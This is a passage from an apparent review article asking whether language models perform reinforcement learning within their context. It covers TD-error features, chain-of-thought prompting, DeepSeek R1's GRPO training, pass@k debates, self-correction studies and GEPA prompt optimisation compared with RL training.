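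Song and colleagues looked for similar heads in Qwen3-32B. They took five attempts at each of 100 writing tasks and randomly labelled each attempt with a reward of 1 or 10, so that the reward didn't depend on the quality of the text. They then measured each head's attention to each attempt and subtracted its attention to the same attempt when every reward was 1. The text was the same in both prompts, so any consistent difference had to come from the labels.

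Song and colleagues tested 2,048 attention heads in the last 32 layers and found that 597 showed a statistically significant correlation with the reward, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Of the 597, 249 attended more to attempts with high rewards and 348 to attempts with low ones. They compare this to RL, where a learner uses both successes and failures.

Many heads show the effect, but it could be tiny in each. With 500 observations per head, a correlation of about 0.09 is statistically significant but accounts for less than 1% of the variation in attention. The team also didn't switch the heads off to see whether the model's writing changed. Attention to a failure doesn't show how the model uses it, since the model might be avoiding the failure or copying it.

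The heads could also be responding to the difference between the numbers 1 and 10, whatever those numbers mean. Labelling the numbers as page numbers instead of rewards would test this. If the same heads responded just as strongly, they would be number detectors, which could be used to learn from rewards but are also needed for many other tasks.

### Temporal-difference errors

Many RL algorithms learn by comparing what happened with what they expected. One of them, Q-learning, keeps an estimate $Q(s, a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After the action earns a reward $r$ and leads to a new state $s'$, it calculates the temporal-difference (TD) error and corrects the estimate:

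$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a), \qquad Q(s, a) \leftarrow Q(s, a) + \alpha\,\delta$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. With $\gamma = 0$, this is the same kind of rule that Schubert and colleagues fitted to Claude's choices.

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for these errors inside Llama 3 70B in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*. Their main task was a game with two choices per episode. Going left first leads to an apple and going right first leads to an orange, and neither move earns points. A second choice of left or right earns points and ends the episode.

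TD errors let a learner credit its first move for a later reward. Suppose it expects 4 points for choosing right at the apple and gets 9. The error is 5, and a learning rate of 0.1 raises the estimate to 4.5. The next time it chooses left at the start, it gets no points but reaches a state worth 4.5. If its estimate for that move was 2 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the error is 0.99 × 4.5 − 2, or about 2.46, which raises the estimate to about 2.25.

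Llama played 100 games of 30 episodes each, with random moves in the first seven episodes. It did significantly better than chance and often found the best strategy, while the 8-billion-parameter version performed roughly at chance. Q-learning described the larger model's choices better than a version of Q-learning that considered only immediate rewards. A model that assumed Llama just repeated its past choices predicted its choices worse than chance, which is evidence against simple imitation in this game.

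The team searched the hidden states with sparse autoencoders. These small networks learn to rebuild a hidden state from a few active features, which researchers hope will each have a recognisable meaning. One feature in layer 34 had a correlation of 0.58 with the Q-learning model's TD error. It also jumped, as a TD error would, when the researchers changed the points or the effects of the moves partway through a game.

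A correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation, and the researchers had picked the best match from many features, so their causal tests are more important. Setting this one feature to zero made Llama play significantly worse and made its choices less like Q-learning. Forcing it to a negative value also weakened the features in later layers that resembled TD errors and estimates of future reward. As a control, they switched off the feature in the same layer that correlated least with the TD error, and Llama's choices did not become less like Q-learning.

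That control is lenient because a feature unrelated to the TD error may have little to do with the game. A stricter control would switch off a feature that tracks the points but not the error. Without it, the damage might only mean that Llama relies on detecting surprising results.

Demircan and colleagues emphasise that Llama learned only to predict the next token, so the feature didn't come from RL training. But the prompt described the model as "an optimal reinforcement learning agent" and gave it the goal of getting as many points as possible. Llama may be calculating something like a TD error because it was instructed to act as an RL learner.

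### Prediction errors without a reward

In a second experiment, Llama predicted the moves of a Q-learning program as it learned to cross a 5 × 5 grid. It predicted the same moves better when the prompt showed the true rewards than when it showed random ones. Switching off four features that closely matched the program's TD errors made the predictions significantly worse, while switching off unrelated features had very little effect. This supports the idea that Llama can represent how a program that learns from rewards will change. But Llama was predicting another learner's behaviour, as the transformers in Algorithm Distillation did, and had no rewards of its own.

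The team's last experiment had no rewards. Llama read a list of words produced by a random walk through a network of 15 named points and predicted the next word. A learner can also use TD errors in this kind of task, to predict which points it will visit later. Demircan and colleagues again found features that correlated with these errors, at up to 0.60. The correlation reached only 0.18 for a simpler measure of how surprising each step was.

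Switching off the best-matching feature reduced Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%, on a task where the highest possible expected accuracy was 25%. Llama evidently uses signals like TD errors to predict ordinary sequences, so finding such a signal while a model plays for points is not enough to show that the model is doing RL.

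## Is step-by-step reasoning a form of reinforcement learning?

Most step-by-step reasoning is not reinforcement learning (RL), because a request to reason contains no reward. Developers do train reasoning models with RL, but that training changes the weights and ends before a user asks anything. RL could happen within the context only when a model tries something, judges the result and tries again, and there is little evidence that models learn much from their own judgements.

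### Asking a model to reason

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues gave PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, eight worked examples with the reasoning written out. PaLM set a new record on the GSM8K math benchmark, ahead of a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a separate verifier. The same year, Takeshi Kojima's group found that a model will also write out its reasoning if the prompt adds "Let's think step by step". *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that this makes the technique easy to use.

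Both prompts work through the text that comes before the answer. If $z$ is the chain of thought, the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z)$$

Asking a model to reason step by step changes which chains of reasoning it is likely to write, and the chain then becomes part of the context for its answer. Suppose a model answers correctly 90% of the time after a useful chain and 30% of the time otherwise. If the request raises the share of useful chains from 20% to 80%, accuracy rises from 42% to 78%, even though nothing in this process scores the model's attempts.

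Worked examples are instructive in Sutton and Barto's sense, because they show the model what good reasoning looks like. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) found that even examples with invalid steps could give over 80–90% of the usual performance, and that it mattered much more whether the steps were relevant to the question and in the right order. Those percentages are of the total score, so the share of the improvement that remains can be much smaller. If direct answers score 40 and valid examples score 60, then 85% of 60 is 51, which is only about half of the gain.

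A more direct comparison supports the same conclusion. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) reports that, on a set of difficult tasks called BIG-Bench Hard, examples with illogical reasoning did nearly as well as examples with logical reasoning and better than examples with answers only. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), GPT-4 decoded messages in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It did about as well with a demonstration that contained many errors as with a correct one.

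Newer evidence qualifies this result. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a recent base model, says that the quality and length of demonstrations can substantially change a base model's reasoning scores. Longer demonstrations generally helped on MATH500. The model's developers left demonstrations out for harder problems, because demonstrations can limit how long the model reasons. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that disrupting the structure of a chain of thought does much more damage than changing its details. It also describes an analysis of over 100 papers in which direct answers sometimes did as well as chains of thought, which helped most on symbolic or multi-step tasks.

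These findings fit the accounts based on pattern recognition and instruction-following. The examples show the model what form its reasoning should take, and the model supplies the content.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes a very different way to get long reasoning. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by applying RL to a base model, without any supervised stage. Even this training began with a chain-of-thought prompt, an instruction to reason before answering.

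For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts. A program gave each one a reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in their marked places. The content of the reasoning earned nothing. GRPO then compared each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

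The result is the attempt's advantage, which takes the place of the reward minus the baseline in REINFORCE. Suppose four of the 16 attempts are correct, leaving aside the reward for format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct attempt gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit, so if the model makes a mistake, fixes it and reaches a correct answer, both the mistake and the fix become more likely.

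After 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with a vote among 16 answers. Its responses also grew much longer and came to include checks and alternative approaches. At one stage, the word "wait" suddenly became more common. DeepSeek attributes the growth in length solely to the model's own adaptation. However, length and accuracy both jumped at step 8,200, when the developers doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, so the limit had also affected the model's behaviour.

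R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To build R1 itself, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning, a reward for keeping to one language, more supervised training, and a second round of RL that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

This is RL by any definition, although the rewards never entered the model's context, just as in InstructGPT's training. It is much less clear what the RL added to the weights.

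### Counting successes over many attempts

RL might teach a model to solve new problems, or it might make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish these possibilities with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of solving it within $k$ attempts is $1 - (1 - p)^k$.

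On a test with two problems, for example, a base model might solve one in 10% of its attempts and the other in 2%. After RL, it might solve the easier problem 90% of the time and never solve the harder one.

| Attempts per problem ($k$) | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 8 | 36% | 50% |
| 32 | 72% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The RL model is far better for a user who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more of the test.

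In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that RL-trained models led at small $k$ in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, but the models they started from overtook them as $k$ grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about nine points at $k = 128$. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RL makes a model more likely to sample solutions it could already produce, but often narrows the range of problems it can solve.

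Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in under 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. On AIME, leaving out one ambiguous case, the base model had one for five of six problems and the RL model for four of six. These samples are small, but they suggest that the models were unlikely to be just guessing. Luck is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

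### When a rare solution counts as an ability

Since a language model gives practically every reply some probability, no solution is strictly new to it. But if RL raised a solution's probability from one in a billion to one in two, most people would call that a new ability. Yue and colleagues accept that with enough attempts, even random tokens would contain the right answer. A large $k$ therefore sets only a practical boundary between old and new abilities.

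RL has trouble crossing that boundary because the model learns nothing from the rewards when every attempt in a group fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that each reward then equals the group's average, so all the advantages are zero. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, all 16 attempts in a group fail 72% of the time.

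That explains a lack of progress on hard problems, but not why a model would lose solutions it already had. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses occur on problems the base model usually fails but can solve with repeated attempts, and attributes them to the model committing to one kind of solution.

### Getting the reasoning without the training

If RL mainly makes likely reasoning more likely, sampling differently might do the same without changing the weights. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, raised the probability of each whole response to the fourth power and sampled in proportion to the result. This favours responses that already have a high probability under the base model.

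The fourth power of a probability $p$ is $p \times \exp(3 \log p)$. By the KL formula, the new distribution is therefore optimal, with $\beta = 1/3$, for a reward equal to the response's log-probability, which does not depend on whether the answer is correct.

A lower temperature is a cruder way to favour likely text, because it adjusts one token at a time. Suppose one opening step leads to a single solution with a probability of 40%, and another leads to three solutions with probabilities of 20% each. With squares instead of fourth powers, a lower temperature gives the openings weights of $0.4^2$ and $(0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2)^2$, so the model chooses the first 31% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses takes account of where each opening leads. The weights become $0.4^2$ and $3 \times 0.2^2$, and the model chooses the first opening 57% of the time.

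Karan and Du couldn't calculate the probabilities of all possible responses, so they approximated. Their program writes a block of text, picks a random point in the response so far, rewrites everything after it, and uses the probabilities of the two versions to decide whether to keep the change. It does this ten times before moving to the next block. They compared it with GRPO training on math problems, and the table gives the percentage solved:

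| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: HumanEval (code) | Phi-3.5-mini: MATH500 | Phi-3.5-mini: HumanEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 40.0 | 21.3 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 47.8 | 58.5 |
| Their sampling method | 74.8 | 57.3 | 50.8 | 73.2 |
| After GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 40.6 | 13.4 |

With Qwen on math problems, a low temperature alone achieved two-thirds of GRPO's gain, and the new method achieved nearly all of it. This is good evidence that much of what RL adds to such scores was already available. The Phi results are less useful because GRPO barely improved that model even on math, so beating GRPO was easy. The new method also needs nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

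Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, steered base models by adding vectors to their internal activations. They sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's chains of thought into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result, and found a vector for each kind that makes the base model more likely to write that kind of sentence. The reasoning model ran alongside the base model as it wrote. When the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's hidden state determined which vector to add.

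For reasoning models trained with RL, steering only 5–12% of the tokens closed about 76% of the gap between the base model and the trained one on math benchmarks. For models trained on another model's reasoning (distillation), steering closed only 11% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has, while distillation adds new ones. Yue and colleagues also found that distillation could extend the range of problems a model solves.

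But the base model relied heavily on the trained model, which determined when to check a line of algebra. Choosing that moment may require detecting that something is wrong with the line. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) gives another reason for caution. Adding a vector calculated from a base model's hidden states made the reasoning model backtrack but not the base model, even though the base model already had the representation.

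### Replies to the pass@k argument

Cai and colleagues tried to make the hardest problems teachable. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of the model's ability, trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then applied RL. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points across five models and three math benchmarks, while ordinary RL lowered it by an average of 0.5 points.

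This shows that training can extend what a model solves in 256 attempts, but not that RL alone did so, because the teacher's solutions add a small amount of distillation. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. A DeepSeek model built for long reasoning solved no AIME 2024 problems on a single attempt, which suggests that a length limit or a strict answer format lowered its score. Some of the gain may come from fixing that.

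The results for ordinary RL also varied widely around their average. It raised the pass@256 of Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, a larger gain than the new method produced, but lowered the pass@256 of Llama 3.1 8B on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4%. Ordinary RL can therefore widen or narrow a model's range, depending on the model and the test. Cai and colleagues also cite *ProRL*, a 2025 paper, as evidence that longer and carefully controlled RL can widen that range.

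*Composition-RL* (2026) tests whether models learn to combine skills. It trains them on pairs of problems, joined so that the model needs the first answer to solve the second. On chains of three problems, longer than any in training, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 69.4% correct, compared with 40.3% after RL on single problems. The model therefore generalised beyond its training data, but average accuracy doesn't show whether the base model would have found the same solutions in many attempts.

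On balance, the evidence suggests that short runs of ordinary RL mostly make a model's existing reasoning more reliable, though there are important exceptions. If so, RL often has a similar result to a good prompt, because both bring out something the model could already do, but this similarity doesn't make prompting a form of RL.

### A chain of thought as a series of episodes

A long reasoning chain often contains several attempts at the same problem. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, propose treating each attempt, or each stretch of exploration, as an episode. They suggest viewing the whole chain as an RL algorithm running on that problem, with the earlier episodes as its training data. This applies the idea behind meta-RL within a single response.

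To judge such a chain, they stop it after each episode and make the model answer immediately. Let $J_j$ be the chance that this answer is right after episode $j$, and $J_j^*$ the chance for the best policy that training could produce with the same number of episodes. The cumulative regret over $k$ episodes is

$$\Delta_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \big(J_j^* - J_j\big)\right]$$

Suppose the model's chances of success after each of four episodes are 20%, 40%, 40% and 70%, and the best possible chances are 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The regret is the sum of the gaps, 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.2, or 1.2. Nobody knows the best possible policy, so Qu and colleagues use a simpler quantity for training, called progress, which is the change in the model's own chance of success from one episode to the next. Here the progress is 20 percentage points for the second episode, zero for the third and 30 for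 the fourth.

They divided reasoning chains from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 into episodes, starting a new one at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". After each episode, they made the model stop and answer. In chains of 6 to 10 episodes, each episode improved the answer. In chains of 41 to 45, accuracy didn't rise with each episode and sometimes fell. Stopping earlier and taking a vote among several immediate answers worked better, whereas a learner that made good use of its experience should do at least as well as the vote.

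Two features of the test make this result weaker evidence about RL. The model was trained to imitate R1's output and was not itself trained with RL. Very long chains also tend to come from hard problems, on which any method makes slow progress.

Qu and colleagues then trained models with a reward for progress as well as for the final answer. Across five math benchmarks, one 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 54.5% before training, 55.0% after ordinary RL and 55.9% with the progress reward. Another went from 44.9% to 46.0% and 47.1%. They describe this as two to three times the gain from ordinary RL, which is accurate but makes gains of 1.4 and 2.2 points sound larger than they are. The models trained with the progress reward also needed about a third fewer tokens than those trained with ordinary RL to get similar results.

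Low regret doesn't require RL within the chain. A model that solves an equation line by line, without false starts, also gets closer to the answer at every step. In addition, the researchers calculate progress from the correct answer, and only the training algorithm receives that measurement. When a user asks a question, the model has no reward to learn from except the judgments it writes about its own work.

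### Where RL could appear in a short chain

Suppose a model has to find two whole numbers that add up to 20 and multiply to 91, and writes the following:

| Step | What the model writes | What it could count as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Try 10 and 10. | Action |
| 2 | 10 × 10 = 100. | Observation |
| 3 | That is 9 too many. | Evaluation |
| 4 | Numbers further apart have a smaller product. | Deduction |
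| 5 | Try 7 and 13. | Action, and possibly a sign of a changed policy |
| 6 | 7 × 13 = 91. | Observation |
| 7 | That is correct. | Evaluation |

A policy change here would be a change in how likely the model is to try 7 and 13, rather than any one of the steps. If that probability rises from 5% before step 3 to 60% after it, the policy for this problem has changed, even though the weights are the same.

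To test whether the evaluation caused the change, an experimenter could replace step 3 with "That is 9 too few", delete step 4 and let the model continue. The model would move in the wrong direction if it relied on the evaluation, but not if it recalculated the product or had already planned to try 7 and 13.

Even a clear effect could come from ordinary deduction. Moving both numbers by $d$ lowers the product by $d^2$, so "9 too many" implies that $d$ is 3, which gives the answer. This feedback practically reveals the right action, unlike the evaluations RL learns from.

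### Retrying without learning

A model can also benefit from judging its attempts without changing its policy at all. Suppose 40% of its attempts are correct, and its own check accepts 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. If it keeps retrying until the check accepts an answer, the final answer is correct with probability

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.8}{0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.3} = 0.64$$

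Accuracy rises from 40% to 64%, although each new attempt still has a 40% chance of being correct. The check filters the attempts, as code does when it keeps only the successful ones. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) proves in a simplified setting that self-checking improves accuracy if the check's errors stay within certain limits, and that the check doesn't have to be strong. In the example, the check helps as long as it accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones.

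A chain of attempts, evaluations and retries therefore counts as RL only if the evaluation of one attempt changes the next in a useful way.

### Do models correct themselves?

Early language models gained little from judging their own reasoning. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) reports that models could not improve their reasoning without outside feedback, and recommends using such feedback where it exists, such as the results of running code. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) reviews similar studies and describes one in which models could not reliably find mistakes even in simple, unambiguous cases.

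Those models came before R1. Current reasoning models check themselves constantly, but according to *First Try Matters* (2025), their reflections mostly confirm the answer they already have, and stopping the excess reflection early saves tokens while maintaining performance. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracks the point in a chain of reasoning where the probability of the answer jumps. The word "wait" sometimes comes before the jump, when the model is reconsidering, and sometimes after it, when the model is only checking again.

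Changes of direction aren't associated with correct answers either. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that shifts in the middle of a chain are infrequent and generally accompany lower accuracy. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) counts bursts of backtracking, which are much more common. At one threshold, they appeared in 77–80% of correct chains on AIME 2024 and in 98–99% of wrong ones. The first burst typically came at about 2,500 words in correct chains and 3,500 in wrong ones.

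Hard problems cause both more backtracking and more wrong answers, so we can't conclude from these figures that backtracking does harm. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in models that reason in hidden states instead of text. The models switched from one answer to another in 32% of cases, and accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the rest. The answer they dropped was usually the wrong option that most resembled the question. This looks like real correction, though the models don't write out a verdict.

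### Does the verdict change the next attempt?

Experiments that alter a chain of thought avoid the problem of hard questions. *Thought Anchors* (2025) replaced single sentences with ones that had a different meaning and compared the final answers over 100 continuations. The most influential sentences were usually about planning or backtracking, so a sentence such as "Wait, that can't be right" often affects the final answer.

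RL within the chain requires this influence, but imitation and instruction-following would also produce it. In ordinary text, a remark that something is wrong usually comes before a different attempt, so a model that predicts text well will write a new attempt after such a remark. If the remark also names a new method, the model may be following its own plan.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses a finer classification. It changes one step of a reasoning chain and sorts the results by whether the model ignores the change, corrects it, or follows it to a wrong answer. The same test would be useful for verdicts, because a model that ignores a false "That is correct" isn't relying on its written evaluations, while one that follows it is, though perhaps only to decide when to stop.

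Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied how a model checks its own answers in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*. They used R1's training recipe to train a model on CountDown, a puzzle much like the Game of 24, and found that switching off as few as three attention heads could stop it from verifying its answers. They found similar components in the base model, which suggests that RL training didn't have to create them from scratch.

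Those heads help the model evaluate an attempt, but they don't show that the model learns from failures what to try next. In CountDown, a model could try combinations in a fixed order and use the check only to recognise the right one. That would be a search with a stopping rule, and earlier failures would not improve the choice of later attempts.

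## What differs when the same guidance is given by prompt or by training?

Prompting usually improves a model's results in far fewer attempts than RL training, but the effect ends when the text leaves the context. Training has a lasting effect, and on some tasks it improves results more. An instruction in the prompt during training can also change how the same rewards affect the weights.

### Persistence and cost

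When a user deletes an instruction from the prompt, the model goes back to behaving exactly as it did before. A prompt is also easier to correct than a weight update, since anyone can read it and delete a bad rule. A weight update keeps working without an instruction in the prompt, but it can affect every other task the model does. Developers can move a prompt's effect into the weights by distillation, which makes it as hard to remove as other trained behavior.

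A model must process an instruction in the prompt on every request. Over a million requests, a 1,000-token instruction adds a billion tokens, although serving systems can reuse much of the computation when many requests begin with the same text. The instruction also takes up context space that other information could use. Training takes much more computation at the start but does not lengthen later requests.

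### The same facts in the context or in the weights

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either in the prompt or through supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning used no rewards, so their results are about learning in the weights generally and not about RL.

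One of their datasets describes fictional celebrities. For some of them, the training text always gives the name before a description, such as the film the person directed. The test gives the description and offers four names. With the whole dataset in its context, the model chose the right name almost every time. After fine-tuning on the same text, it almost never did, although random guesses would be right 25% of the time. It always preferred the names that had followed a description in training, which belonged to other people.

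The gap was smaller on other material. The model still reversed comparisons between things with invented names ("femp are more dangerous than glon") better from context than after fine-tuning. In a larger set of linked facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, the fine-tuned model did better than chance on reversals, perhaps because related facts supported the same answer. Context helped very little for categories about which the model had seen only one fact.

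Lampinen and colleagues then put the training data in a model's context, had the model draw inferences from it, and added those inferences to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model improved greatly, and in many cases it did better than the model given the facts in context. The weights could evidently store the reversed facts, but the model had not learned them from ordinary fine-tuning.

RL might not have the same weakness, because it trains a model on its own attempts, which can already contain such inferences. The study also tested only one model and used mostly invented words, which may have made the facts harder to use.

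### Rewriting a prompt after reading its failures

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, compared RL training with a program that improves a prompt automatically. The program, also called GEPA (for "Genetic-Pareto"), keeps a collection of prompts and repeats these steps:

1. Choose a prompt from the collection and run it on a few training questions.
2. Record the model's reasoning, its score and any written feedback, such as an error message.
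3. Have a language model read this record, work out what went wrong and rewrite the prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same questions, and discard it if the score doesn't improve.
5. Otherwise, test it on a larger validation set and add it to the collection.

To choose a prompt to build on, GEPA samples at random from those that do best on at least one validation question, favouring those that lead on more questions. On four tasks, this gained 12.4 points on average, compared with 6.1 for always choosing the prompt with the best average score so far.

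In one task, the model searches for documents twice before it answers a question. The starting prompt for the second search contained only the names of the inputs and an instruction to write a query. GEPA's version included an explanation that the query should target what the first search had missed, along with examples.

As with Monea and colleagues' filter for successful attempts, the whole loop resembles RL, but the model answering the questions only has to follow the resulting instructions.

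The main experiment used Qwen3-8B. The RL method was GRPO, which had 24,000 attempts for each task:

| Task | Start | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims against several documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private information) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
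| IFBench (following checkable constraints) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

On average, GEPA gained 9.6 points and GRPO gained 3.7. But GRPO was clearly better on AIME, and the two were nearly equal on the other math benchmark.

Agrawal and colleagues write that GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer attempts than GRPO. That figure comes from IFBench and compares the 678 attempts GEPA made before finding its final prompt with all of GRPO's attempts. When all of GEPA's attempts are counted too, it used between 3 and 13 times fewer.

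The RL results were also weak. GRPO barely improved HotpotQA and did slightly worse than the starting model on IFBench, where Pyatkin and colleagues had used RL to raise a different model's score by 19 points. The GEPA paper notes that recent projects often use hundreds of thousands of attempts for GRPO. The experiment is good evidence that GEPA does better when attempts are limited, but it doesn't show what longer RL training would achieve.

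The comparison between GEPA and GRPO also didn't give the same guidance through the prompt and through training. GRPO received one number per attempt, while GEPA could use text explaining why an attempt had failed. Some of GEPA's advantage may come from this extra information rather than from putting the lessons in a prompt.

Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3-8B also raised the average score of GPT-4.1 mini from 53.0 to 62.0, compared with 65.2 for prompts written for GPT-4.1 mini itself. Weight updates for Qwen can't be transferred to a different model this way.

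### Later tests of GEPA

With very few calls, GEPA often finds no improvement. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) reports that 15 of 21 GEPA runs with a limit of 250 calls returned the original five-word prompt. With 1,000 calls, only 5% of runs did so.

The gain from optimizing a prompt also depends on the starting prompt. In *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026), GEPA couldn't improve a prompt for the AMC math competition that already scored close to the maximum. *ESPO* (2026) started with deliberately bad prompts that scored 31.1% on average across seven datasets. GEPA raised the average to 70.9%, but much of a gain like that comes from fixing the flaws put into the starting prompts. The paper's own method reached 74.7%, often with shorter prompts, and the paper criticises GEPA for adding redundant rules.

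*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) found that GEPA significantly improved a DeepSeek model's results on MATH500, while a hand-written prompt did not. The average response time also fell from 65.9 to 45.8 seconds. Many of the rules GEPA added were about the form of the answer, such as putting only the final result in a box and giving exact values instead of decimals, so some of the improvement may come from answers being easier for the marking program to read. The result comes from a single run, and another run might not find an equally good prompt.

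### The same experience by both routes

A fairer comparison gives both routes the same attempts and feedback. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, using Qwen3.5-9B on four streams of related tasks: fixing bugs in one code library, managing files through an app's programming interface, taking measurements in ScienceWorld, and correcting queries to one database. The model made 16 scored attempts at each new task before it could learn from that task.

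To adapt the context, the researchers' code added earlier attempts with their results and feedback. To adapt the weights, they used either GRPO or SDPO, the self-distillation method of Hübotter and colleagues:

| What changed from task to task | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Weights, by SDPO | 27.1% |
| Weights, by GRPO | 37.0% |
| Context, with the best selection rule | 49.4% |
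| Context and weights, by GRPO | 51.6% |

The best selection rule kept one successful attempt per task until the space ran out. A version that also included failed attempts reached only 43.5%, which fits Monea and colleagues' finding that models learn more from successes.

The streams had only 21 to 44 tasks each, which gave the quicker route an advantage. On the longest stream, the database tasks, GRPO alone did slightly better than any form of context alone (33.1% against 32.7%). Adding GRPO to the best context rule gained 2.2 points, which is small relative to the standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3. Adding it to the rule that let in failures produced a larger and more consistent gain of 6.3 points, which appeared in all 20 combinations of stream and task order.

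The two routes also changed the model's behaviour in different ways. With past attempts in its context, the model almost stopped looking up the app's documentation, because it could copy the right procedure. But in the database stream, it also increasingly skipped useful checks, submitting answers without first running a query to test them. When Mirtaheri and colleagues added GRPO, the model resumed running queries but still made few unnecessary lookups. This suggests that the context mainly gave the model knowledge of its environment, while the rewards corrected how it used that knowledge.

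### Where training goes further

In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) argue that changing the context alone usually can't match the gains from changing the weights. Their method alternates between improving a set of prompts with GEPA and using RL to train the model with those prompts in its context. The team includes the first author of the GEPA paper.

Tiwari and colleagues tested the resulting weights and prompts separately. On a hard version of HoVer, the trained weights with the original prompt solved 11.6%, the original weights with the new prompts solved 10.6%, and the trained weights with the new prompts solved 21.2%. On math problems, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 47.2%, and almost all of that gain came from the weights. They attribute this to the starting model's poor instruction-following, since a model can't benefit much from a prompt it doesn't follow.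 These tests may understate what training or prompting can do alone, because the weights and prompts had developed together.

A prompt can help RL get started on problems that the model almost never solves. In an artificial task that required finding a path between two points in a network, ordinary RL made almost no progress for about 250 steps, because nearly every attempt failed and received the same reward. RL combined with GEPA, a prompt optimizer, began to succeed at about step 50. GEPA used written feedback on where each path went wrong to produce advice for the model, which led to a few successes that RL could reinforce. *P^2O* (2026) similarly uses GEPA to find prompts for hard problems during RL training.

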